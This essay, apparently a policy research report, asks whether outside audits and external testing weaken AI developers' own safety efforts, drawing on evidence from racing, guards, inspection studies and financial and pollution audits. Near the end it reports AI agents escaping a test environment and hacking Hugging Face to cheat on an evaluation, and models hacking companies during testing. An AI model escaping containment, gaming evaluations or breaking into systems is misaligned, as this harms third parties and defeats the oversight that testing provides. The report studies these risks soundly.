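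### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing removes much of the noise because the same drivers race on the same tracks in the same weather while their cars become safer, as the economist Russell Sobel points out in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used this setting in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* and found strong evidence of risk compensation. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, too little to increase injuries.

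If a 10% improvement makes each accident 10% less likely to injure the driver, and 2% more recklessness causes 2% more accidents, then injuries fall to 0.9 × 1.02, or 91.8% of their old level. That is a drop of 8.2% instead of the 10% expected with no change in recklessness, so the offset is 18%. The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports a later analysis by Andrew Maness of 662 races from 1994 to 2013, in which a 10% improvement led to as much as 3.8% more recklessness. The same arithmetic gives an offset of up to 34%.

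These figures count only injuries to drivers. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major safety rule in the same sport led to more accidents and more risk to spectators and pit crews. The drivers kept most of the benefit of their protection while unprotected people bore some of the added risk, which is what makes an offset harmful. Offsets in racing can also be much larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average.

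Racing is probably closer to competition between AI companies than commuting is, because a racing driver gains a place by taking a risk that a rival declines, whereas a commuter gains a few minutes. But racing drivers chose to take risks for a living, so their reactions to danger may be unusual.

### Caps, helmets and roofs

In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied American rules requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin. He found no fall in aspirin poisonings that he could credit to the caps, and an increase in poisonings from other painkillers. He called this a lulling effect, in which parents who believe a bottle is childproof become careless with medicines generally, including those without the cap. Like Peltzman, he had to estimate what would have happened without the rule. If the effect is real, an operator's filter that blocks one kind of harm might make an AI developer careless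 about harms the filter doesn't screen for.

By contrast, 18 of the 23 bicycle helmet studies that Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed in 2019 found no evidence that helmet use is associated with riskier riding, while three found some and two were mixed. But many cyclists choose whether to wear a helmet, and careful ones may wear one more often, so these comparisons can hide compensation. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, by de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, cites a finding from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that people who chose to wear masks outdoors also kept further away from others. This finding has the same problem, since one safe habit may encourage another, or cautious people may just do both.

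De la Garza and colleagues had roofers lay shingles on a real sloped roof inside a virtual scene that made it seem 20 feet high. With guardrails and a fall-arrest rope, the roofers stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and stayed exposed for longer. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%, though they may have been bolder because they could not actually fall 20 feet. The researchers believe that people compensate less when they feel they have chosen the precaution. In an earlier study, pizza-delivery drivers who set their own target for stopping at intersections also began to use turn signals and seat belts more, while drivers whose managers set the same target for them did not.

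The table gathers the cases that allow a rough estimate of the offset.

| Safeguard | What happened | Approximate offset |
|---|---|---|
| US car rules from 1966 (Peltzman) | No fall in total deaths | 100%, disputed |
| US seat-belt laws (Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues) | Fewer occupant deaths, little change outside cars | Too small to detect in most tests |
| Airbags and antilock brakes (Winston and colleagues) | No significant change in collisions or injuries | Up to 100%, imprecise |
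| Stock cars, 1972–1993 (Sobel and Nesbit) | Slightly more recklessness | 18% |
| Stock cars, 1994–2013 (Maness) | More recklessness | Up to 34% |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | Driver casualties unchanged | 100% |

No single figure is typical, but offsets between zero and about a third fit most of the better evidence. The study by Winston and colleagues is the main reason not to rule out larger offsets for ordinary drivers. None of the studies in the table establishes that a safeguard caused more total harm than it prevented. Different people responded very differently to the same kind of device, so the conditions matter more than the average offset.

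### When people compensate, and when a company would

In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund described compensation as "using up" added safety through riskier actions. He set out four conditions for it: the person notices the safeguard, is affected by it, has a motive to take more risk, and has room to do so.

Drivers hardly react to safety features they can't see. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, gives the example of protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about, and argues that something as visible as a seat belt must change behaviour at least a little. An AI developer knows about a testing body it gives access to and an insurer it buys cover from, but may not know about an operator's filter. Even if someone in sales or policy knows about the filter, the people who set the testing budget may never hear of it.

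Economists expect people who wear seat belts to take more risks because the belt lowers their own chance of dying. An outside safeguard affects an AI developer's incentives only by reducing the developer's own losses. If a filter prevents harm that nobody could have traced to the developer, it gives the developer no reason to take less care, just as a small stake limited crowding out in the models.

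Bjoernskau argues in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that drivers compensate only if they have both a motive and a way to do so. An AI company rarely lacks the motive, because testing, refusals and delay are costly.

Companies differ most in how much they can change in response to a safeguard. A developer bound by a contract, or already releasing as fast as it can, has little room to respond. But a driver can adjust only a few things, chiefly speed and attention, whereas a company can change staffing, testing time, refusal thresholds, release dates and prices. If an outsider fixes one of these, the company can still change the others.

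### Firms under safety rules

From December 2017, a US rule required most long-haul trucks to carry electronic devices that record driving hours, replacing paper logs that drivers could falsify. In a 2021 study of the rule, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small carriers with large ones, many of which already had the devices. Small carriers obeyed the limits on hours much better than before, but their accidents did not fall, and inspectors cited their drivers more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. Drivers who could no longer drive extra hours apparently tried to cover the same distance in less time.

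The pressure came from lost income, not from the device making anyone feel safer, so this isn't strictly risk compensation. But an outside safeguard still enforced one kind of care while the regulated party gave up another, which is probably the more common problem for businesses. Something similar happened when Italy introduced penalty points for drivers. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) found that seat-belt offences fell by 68% while other offences barely changed. They found that road accidents fell by 10%, but also that there was a strong compensating effect in injuries, and they argue that drivers' selective obedience led to additional dangerous speeding and drunk driving.

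After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered more security at American nuclear power plants. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, listed ways in which a plant could obey and still weaken its guard force. It could tire existing guards with longer hours, hire quickly with less training and fewer background checks, or hold down pay to protect profits. An advocacy group's interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that all three were happening at some plants. The companies supplied the guard numbers that the regulator could count and cut back on qualities that were harder to count. The interviews did not show how common these responses were.

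### Whether more guards can mean less security

Bunn was replying to *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan's warning about shirking, overcompensation and traitors among extra guards. Bunn agreed that each guard's performance depends on the others, unlike that of spare parts. But he pointed out that Sagan's figures for shirking were assumptions, and that a small change in them reverses the result.

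In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so in a force of six, each guard's effectiveness is zero. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 85% for each guard added, so it never reaches zero. He also tried 95%, and a version in which a lone guard is only 10% effective and each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until the force reaches ten. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

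| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Weak alone, better together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards makes each guard worthless. Neither he nor Sagan had data on the true curve.

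For AI, the row for two guards matters most, since a model often has one developer and one main outside layer. Two guards do better than one on every version of the curve, including Sagan's. If both guards kept their full 75% effectiveness, they would succeed 94% of the time. Shirking offsets 52% of the second guard's expected gain on Sagan's assumption, and 37% or 11% on Bunn's milder ones. Shirking alone would make a second guard harmful only if it cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%.

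Bunn also gave reasons why guards might work better in larger numbers. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were so badly outgunned, and guards who expected to win would be more likely to stay. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a traitor less dangerous. Bunn also objected to measuring effectiveness against a fixed threat, because extra guards who add little against three attackers may be decisive against ten. A safety team that feels outmatched at an AI company might likewise work harder once it had outside help, though this is a guess.

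In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of Sagan's ideas, only infiltration made security backfire, and that result depended heavily on the chosen inputs. Managers in the simulation can properly supervise ten guards. With ten guards, about 0.05% are infiltrators, but with twelve the share jumps to 1%. One infiltrator multiplies the attackers' strength by eleven, so hiring two guards too many roughly doubles that strength. Managers respond to the resulting drop in security by hiring still more guards. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, security reached its target.

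Overcompensation looks harmless for a similar reason. Managers in the simulation start no new dangerous projects once they see security fall 15% short of the target, which limits their overcompensation before it can cause a collapse. But they still lose their margin for error, because they expand until security is barely adequate, no matter how weak the attackers were at the start. An AI developer that widened release until its protection was barely adequate would lose its margin in the same way.

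### Inspecting what a robot has already inspected

Shirking by guards is hard to measure because they rarely face real attacks, but researchers can measure it directly in inspection work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and participants moved a small window over each one to sharpen it, so the researchers could record how much of the board each person examined and for how long. A robotic arm moved over real boards as if inspecting them. Some participants worked alone. The researchers told others that the robot had checked their boards first, and showed them red marks around the defects it had supposedly found.

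The robot's marks were right for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed five defects. Participants who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3. The two groups searched equally large areas for equally long and rated their effort and sense of responsibility about the same. The researchers conclude that people who worked with the robot probably looked at the boards without attending to them closely.

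The gap between 4.2 and 3.3 is small compared with the robot's benefit. People alone found only about 80% of all the defects, so they would have missed roughly 19 of 96. With the robot and undiminished attention, they would have missed about 0.8. They actually missed 1.7, assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place. The loss was less than one defect out of an expected gain of about 18, an offset of about 5%. Even so, more than twice as many defects got past both checks as would have with full attention. The 5% may be all that matters to a factory, but the doubling matters more when a failure could be catastrophic.

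The experiment was small, and all the participants were students with a background in the study of human performance, who received course credits but no reward for finding defects. The main result rests on five images and has a p-value of 0.029, which seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The design also can't fully separate the effect of trusting a partner from the effect of the marks, since a red circle in one corner of an image may draw the eye away from a scratch in another. The researchers call for a larger replication.

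Cymek and Manzey found that people who checked the quality of chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague checked less often over time, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. In an experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. The groups' output did not differ, but those with a robot tended to report making less effort. People seem most likely to loaf when their partner is very reliable and nobody can tell who contributed what, as is the case for two auditors who share a client.

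### From people to companies

The findings on attention apply most directly to AI developers, because companies consist of people. A developer's testers who know that a respected outside body will examine the same model might search for as long as before but notice fewer flaws. Comparing hours worked or asking the testers would miss this, since neither measure showed an effect in the circuit-board study. Planting known flaws and counting how many the testers find would reveal it. Bunn proposed a similar test for guards, using the mock attacks that nuclear sites already run. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. He warned that guards know when a test is taking place, which tends to hide the effect being measured.

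In the inspection experiments, the people who loafed came second, after someone with a good record. A developer usually comes first, and the outside tester or operator receives a model that the developer has already checked. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about the outsider's attention than about the developer's. They did not examine whether people also relax when they know that a check will follow.

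Drivers are a less reliable guide to how executives set budgets, because drivers respond within seconds to a feeling of safety and risk injury themselves, while executives respond to reports and forecasts and mostly stand to lose money. Evidence on car insurance may therefore be more relevant to executives than evidence on seat belts. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used state data from 1970 to 1998 and found that insurance made drivers less careful and increased traffic deaths. Alma Cohen co-wrote both this study and the belt study, using similar methods, so the contrast between the results is suggestive. Drivers responded to protection from financial loss but not detectably to protection from injury. If an outside safeguard shields a company from lawsuits, the company is more like an insured driver than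 a belted one.

Building Speed recounts that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and deaths were back to their old level within two years. People became careful when the road felt strange and relaxed as it grew familiar. Drivers can become careful again the next time the road is icy, but a company that has disbanded a testing team because outsiders were doing the work can't rebuild it as quickly, and it may not get a warning that it needs to.

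An organisation can lose its familiarity with danger without anyone deciding to. By 2015, only eight of the full-time drivers in stock-car racing's top series had been racing there in 2001, the last year a driver died in one of the sport's three main series. The rest knew about fatal crashes only from others. Frontier AI companies have grown quickly and have had few serious accidents of their own, so most of their staff start out in the same position.

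## Outside audits and the strength of a company's own controls

A company with an outside auditor and an AI developer with an outside tester both pay for their own safeguards, know that outsiders will examine them, and can respond by doing more or less themselves. Accounting researchers have studied this decision for decades, and their work is a closer guide to AI companies than studies of drivers or roofers.

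In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm checks whether a company's published accounts contain errors or fraud serious enough to mislead investors. Internal controls are the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors and fraud, such as requiring a second person to approve every large payment or comparing the books with bank statements every month. Accountants call a serious gap in these controls a material weakness. Many companies also employ internal auditors to check that the controls work. American rules don't let a company count its outside auditor as one of its own controls, but a company can still spend less on controls if it expects that auditor to catch what they miss.

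### What organisations choose to buy

The main evidence that outside audits can replace internal effort comes from *Management trade-offs of internal control and external auditor expertise* (2003), a study of municipalities. Managers who employed no internal auditors, or whose accounting staff had little expertise, tended to hire outside auditors with more specialised knowledge. The researchers interpret this as a conscious trade-off, apparently linked to the cost of hiring internal staff.

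The managers were making up for weak internal checks, whereas the worry about AI developers is that strong outside checks will weaken internal ones. If the two kinds of check are substitutes, each of these effects implies the other. Suppose an expert on a town's staff would catch $50,000 of errors a year, a specialist auditor would catch $60,000, and the two together would catch $80,000 because they would find many of the same errors. Having either one makes the other worth $30,000 less, so a town with the auditor has no reason to pay the expert more than $20,000.

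The finding covers what the municipalities bought but not how many errors remained in their accounts, so it can't be used to estimate an offset. The managers also chose both checks and could plan them together, whereas an AI developer has much less say over how thorough a government tester will be.

Studies of companies usually measure outside checking by the audit fee. Companies with more internal checking should pay lower fees if internal and outside checks are substitutes, and higher fees if they are complements. Hay, Knechel and Ling (2008) found that companies with more internal auditing and stronger governance, meaning closer supervision of managers by the board, paid higher fees and so bought more outside auditing. Singh and Newby (2010), in *Internal audit and audit fees*, likewise concluded that companies use internal and outside audit as complements.

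Hay, Knechel and Ling found this relationship only where regulation was lighter. Boo and Sharma (2008), in *Effect of regulatory oversight on the association between internal governance characteristics*, found a similar pattern when comparing industrial companies with financial companies and utilities, which face additional regulation. In the more regulated companies, audit fees were less closely related to the size and independence of the board and of its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. They suggest that the regulator partly does the auditor's job.

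Another possibility is that regulation makes every company buy similar checks, which leaves less variation to detect. On either explanation, inside and outside checks rise together mostly where companies are free to choose, because a cautious board will probably buy more of both. Voluntary testing of AI models could show the same pattern. The most careful developers might invite the most testers, even if testing made none of them more careful.

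*The relationship between audit committees, external auditors, and internal control systems*, a review by Wehrhahn and Velte, covers 71 studies, 52 of them American. The results are fairly consistent in linking better company controls to lower audit fees, fewer hours of audit work and shorter delays, but mixed on how the auditor affects the controls. One study linked larger audit firms to more disclosure of material weaknesses, and another found the opposite. Studies linked audits by the four biggest accounting firms both to better controls and to a lower chance that a known weakness would be fixed.

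Lower fees for companies with better controls are compatible with the higher fees that Hay, Knechel and Ling found, because the two measures differ. A company can pay for a large internal audit department and still have poor controls. Companies may buy more internal and outside checking together, while an auditor who finds that the controls work can safely do less. Outside checks therefore also adjust to a company's own controls, and a company with a good reputation may get a lighter check.

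### What a correlation can hide

Large and complicated companies need more checking of every kind, and this alone is enough to make outside auditing and internal controls rise together across companies. Suppose a simple company spends $4 million on outside auditing and $10 million on its own controls, while a complicated one spends $20 million and $50 million. Each cuts its spending on controls by 50 cents for every extra dollar of outside auditing. If a new law doubles outside auditing, the simple company will spend $8 million on each and the complicated company $40 million on each. The complicated company spends more on both before and after the law, although auditing has crowded out controls in both companies.

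A negative correlation can mislead too. An organisation whose finance department has collapsed may hire a specialist auditor in response, and a researcher who sees only the weak staff and the strong auditor might conclude that the auditor had replaced the staff. Fees can also mislead, because auditors charge more for clients they think are risky, even for the same amount of work.

Better evidence comes from changes that the company didn't choose, such as several changes to US rules on which companies need an outside audit of their controls.

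### Exempting small companies

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls and an outside auditor to test them. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), larger companies have needed the outside audit since 2004. The SEC, which regulates public companies, repeatedly delayed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of public float (the value of shares in public hands), and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Exempt companies still have to assess themselves, so comparing them with the others shows what the outside audit adds.

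Companies with $70 million and $80 million of public float are probably much alike, except that the larger ones generally need an outside audit of their controls. Four accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, used the cutoff between them to study companies with between $25 million and $125 million of public float from 2004 to 2015. Companies that needed the audit paid 50% more in audit fees, and their overhead costs, which the professors used as a rough measure of internal effort, were 25% higher. Overhead would have been lower if companies had handed the work to the auditor.

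Companies' internal effort also seems to have depended on how hard the auditors worked. The difference in overhead shrank and was no longer statistically significant in 2009 and 2010, and the difference in fees also shrank. The professors connect this with regulators' concern that companies had become less attentive to their controls. Regulators then pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly, and both differences returned in 2011.

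Twenty-five percent is a lot for work on controls alone, because overhead also includes sales staff, executives' pay and office rent. Some companies may have held their public float below $75 million to avoid the audit, which would make the two groups less comparable. Some of the extra effort may have gone into satisfying the auditor, as GAO lists staff time spent answering auditors' questions and retrieving documents among the hidden costs of compliance. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-off.

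The four professors found that the extra effort didn't measurably reduce two common signs of unreliable accounts, restatements (corrections to published accounts) and unusual accounting adjustments. Companies with the outside check reported control problems slightly less often, which the professors took as a sign of better controls.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, viewed the outside check more favourably. They compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 (freewritings.law, 2018), and estimated that exemption saved companies $388 million in fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies failed to report ineffective controls and did not fix them, which Ge and colleagues estimated reduced operating performance by $719 million. The failure to report also delayed a $935 million fall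 in the companies' market value, so investors paid too much for their shares in the meantime.

These estimates concern the companies' honesty and effort, not the auditors'. They suggest that an outside check makes some managers fix problems they would otherwise ignore. However, bad management could cause both weak controls and poor performance, in which case an audit would have recovered less than $719 million. All the exempt companies saved on fees, but only a fraction of them bore the losses. That may be why the comparison around the $75 million cutoff found no improvement, since an average can hide a large benefit at a few companies.

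In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption from control audits to most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compared changes at these companies with changes at companies just above the limit. The newly exempt companies rarely paid for a control audit voluntarily, and they didn't report more material weaknesses or misstatements than the others.

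This result doesn't show whether the audits had been replacing internal effort. If they had, companies that lost them might have increased their own effort and kept their accounts just as reliable. But the accounts would also have stayed as reliable if the audits had never mattered. Companies may also keep controls they have already built, so removing an audit may not reverse the effect of adding one. A company without an auditor may find fewer of its own weaknesses, which would make its controls look better than they are.

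An outside check can also give false comfort. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. A manager who trusted the favourable opinion would have had little reason to look further.

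A proposed SEC rule change could give researchers a bigger test of how much companies adjust their own controls, because it would remove the outside check from larger companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require the check only of companies with at least $2 billion of public float for two years in a row (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The SEC estimates that this would newly exempt 26.7% of the companies it regulates (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that about 81% of companies would then have no such check by default. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in late September that accounting firms were trying to protect the fees and that the SEC had not yet approved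 the change.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

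Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each plant in this group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
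|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings of the same pollutant that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with independent readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average pollution after the experiment, in standard deviations from the reference average | 0.08 above | 0.14 below |

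The upper rows concern the auditors' honesty. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing better firms. The bottom row concerns the plants' effort. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped.

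Only the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Plants slightly over the limit did not clean up because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

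This fits the model in which outsiders don't reduce the harm from a failure but increase the developer's own loss. The auditors removed no pollution, and their reports mattered because the regulator could use them to punish plants. The new rules were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment which had the largest effect, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. The experiment also compared honest audits with largely dishonest ones rather than with no audits, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if a regulator added a second honest auditor.

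### Two auditors for one company

In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and share responsibility for the result, but each firm may leave work to the other. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, show in a theoretical model that pairing a big firm with a small one can lead to this free riding and produce less precise evidence than an audit by one firm would.

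A simplified version of the argument uses the constant-cost example, in which whoever has the most at stake does all the work. A single auditor that would lose 100 by missing a serious error works until the chance of missing one is 1%. If two firms share that loss, with the big firm bearing 60 and the small firm 40, the small firm does nothing and the big firm stops when the chance of a miss is 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Adding the second auditor makes a miss more likely because it reduces what the first has at stake. If each firm bore the full 100, the chance of a miss would be 1%, the same as with one auditor.

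In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander asked 47 senior auditors and partners from one of the four biggest accounting firms to judge whether a company in a case was likely to stay in business. Some expected a review by colleagues, some worked under a joint audit, and some expected no review. The three groups went about the judgement in the same way, but the joint-audit group was less sceptical of the company's prospects than either the group expecting a review or the group expecting none.

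The pattern resembles the one in the circuit-board experiment, where people searched for as long as before but found fewer defects. However, each group had about 16 people judging only one case, so the result could be partly due to chance. Greater scepticism also isn't always more accurate. The European Commission had suggested that joint audits would make auditors more sceptical, but Hoos and colleagues note that studies of real audits haven't found better quality.

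These findings are about the checkers, so they matter only indirectly for the company's own effort. If two outside testers relax because they share a client, the company faces a weaker threat of discovery than it would from one tester who took all the blame for missed problems.

### When audits add to internal effort

Audits raised internal effort where auditors checked a company's work without doing it themselves. American auditors test controls but don't run them, and the Gujarat auditors measured pollution that only the plants could reduce. Such audits make neglect more likely to be discovered, but they increase internal effort only if discovery has serious consequences and the auditor does the job properly. A developer that could release a model regardless of what an outside tester reported would face little consequence from a bad report, like a Gujarat plant just over the limit.

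Audits seem to replace internal effort when they provide something the organisation would otherwise have to provide itself. The municipalities' specialist auditors probably knew how such accounts go wrong, which a more expert accounting department would also have known. The managers had no reason to buy the same knowledge twice, especially since they paid for both the auditors and the accounting staff.

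The evidence that audits can raise an organisation's own effort is stronger than the evidence that they replace it, because the first includes a randomised experiment and the second is mostly correlational. But ordinary audits were nearly useless where that experiment took place, so the plants had little outside help to rely on. None of these studies randomly assigned organisations an excellent outside auditor and then measured how many of its own accountants each organisation kept.

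An outside audit can both strengthen and weaken a company's own controls. A report that lists errors exposes neglect, but it also saves the company the trouble of finding those errors itself. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the company's own work went into looking for the same errors.

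## External testing of AI models and the developer's own testing

An outside tester of an AI model, like a financial auditor, checks a company's work and may find what its staff missed. But the tester usually has much less access than an auditor, and often needs the developer's permission to get any. This limits how far a developer can sensibly rely on the tester and leaves more places where risk can build up unobserved.

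### Who tests, and what they can see

Developers give their models to the UK's AI Security Institute voluntarily. A request interrupted this access in September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traced it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

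The American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a recent request that its staff report informally to a White House office. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The White House still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public couldn't check how long the tests take or what counts as passing.

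Private evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Irregular Security. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that allow deeper access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. These developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Readers of a favourable report may have no way of knowing how long the tester had to examine the model.

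The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge one system. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Current audits reach the first level at best, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The paper recommends that the developers closest to the state of the art move soon to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and judge the company as a whole.

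Many of the paper's writers work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. They therefore have an interest in calling for more of it, though they also say that present audits can establish little, which doesn't flatter their own work.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body for the most capable AI systems, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide how outside auditors earn certification. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. Unlike FINRA, which answers to the SEC, it would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft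 executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill. As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

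On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that relies on self-regulation. In December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies must have an outside auditor in place a month before their own minimum standards for technical controls are due, so the first auditors may start before there is a finished standard to check against.

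| Proposal | What outsiders would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Audit each of the six signatories | Auditors due by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing their work; voluntary |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Test and audit to shared standards | Launch planned by early 2027; no enforcement powers announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Carry out compulsory audits | Awaiting a House vote in mid-September; lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
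| Testing by rival companies | Examine each other's models before release | Proposed by Elon Musk in September |

Outside testing could weaken a developer's own testing in four ways. The developer could drop tests that seem to duplicate the outside ones, treat a clean result as permission to release, prepare for the tests it knows are coming, or let risk build up in areas outsiders don't test.

### Dropping tests that look duplicated

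A developer that expects an outside body to test its model for hacking ability may stop running some of its own hacking tests. Suppose a model has 20 flaws that would help hackers. The developer's tests find 80% of them, an outsider's tests find 50%, and the two search independently. Together they miss two flaws, compared with four if the developer tested alone. If the developer drops its tests, ten flaws remain. Outside testing would have removed two flaws, but dropping the developer's tests adds eight, an offset of 400%. Dropping tests that seem redundant does this much damage when the outsider's tests are weaker, which is likely if the outsider has less time and less access.

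If developers were relying on external testing in place of their own, they would run fewer tests in the areas that outsiders cover and as many as before elsewhere. Hacking is the obvious area to watch, since it is the subject of the American framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing their models' hacking ability in summer 2026, more than two and a half years after the UK institute opened. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing. These incidents show that developers had not handed hacking tests over entirely, but they don't show how many other tests the companies had cancelled.

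A developer can also replace its own testing by paying a firm such as Irregular, which evaluates AI models as a business, to run tests its staff would otherwise run. The municipalities did the same when they hired specialist auditors. Protection could rise or fall, depending on who does the work better. Outside testers can also cause harm. Irregular's misconfigurations gave models internet access during some evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Such harm doesn't count towards the offset, because it doesn't come from a change in the developer's behaviour, but it does reduce the benefit of adding the tester.

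### Treating a clean result as permission

A clean result from an outside test should make a developer somewhat less worried. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous flaw, and it won't release a model if the chance is above 10%. The outside test catches the flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.88, or about 9%, and the developer releases the model.

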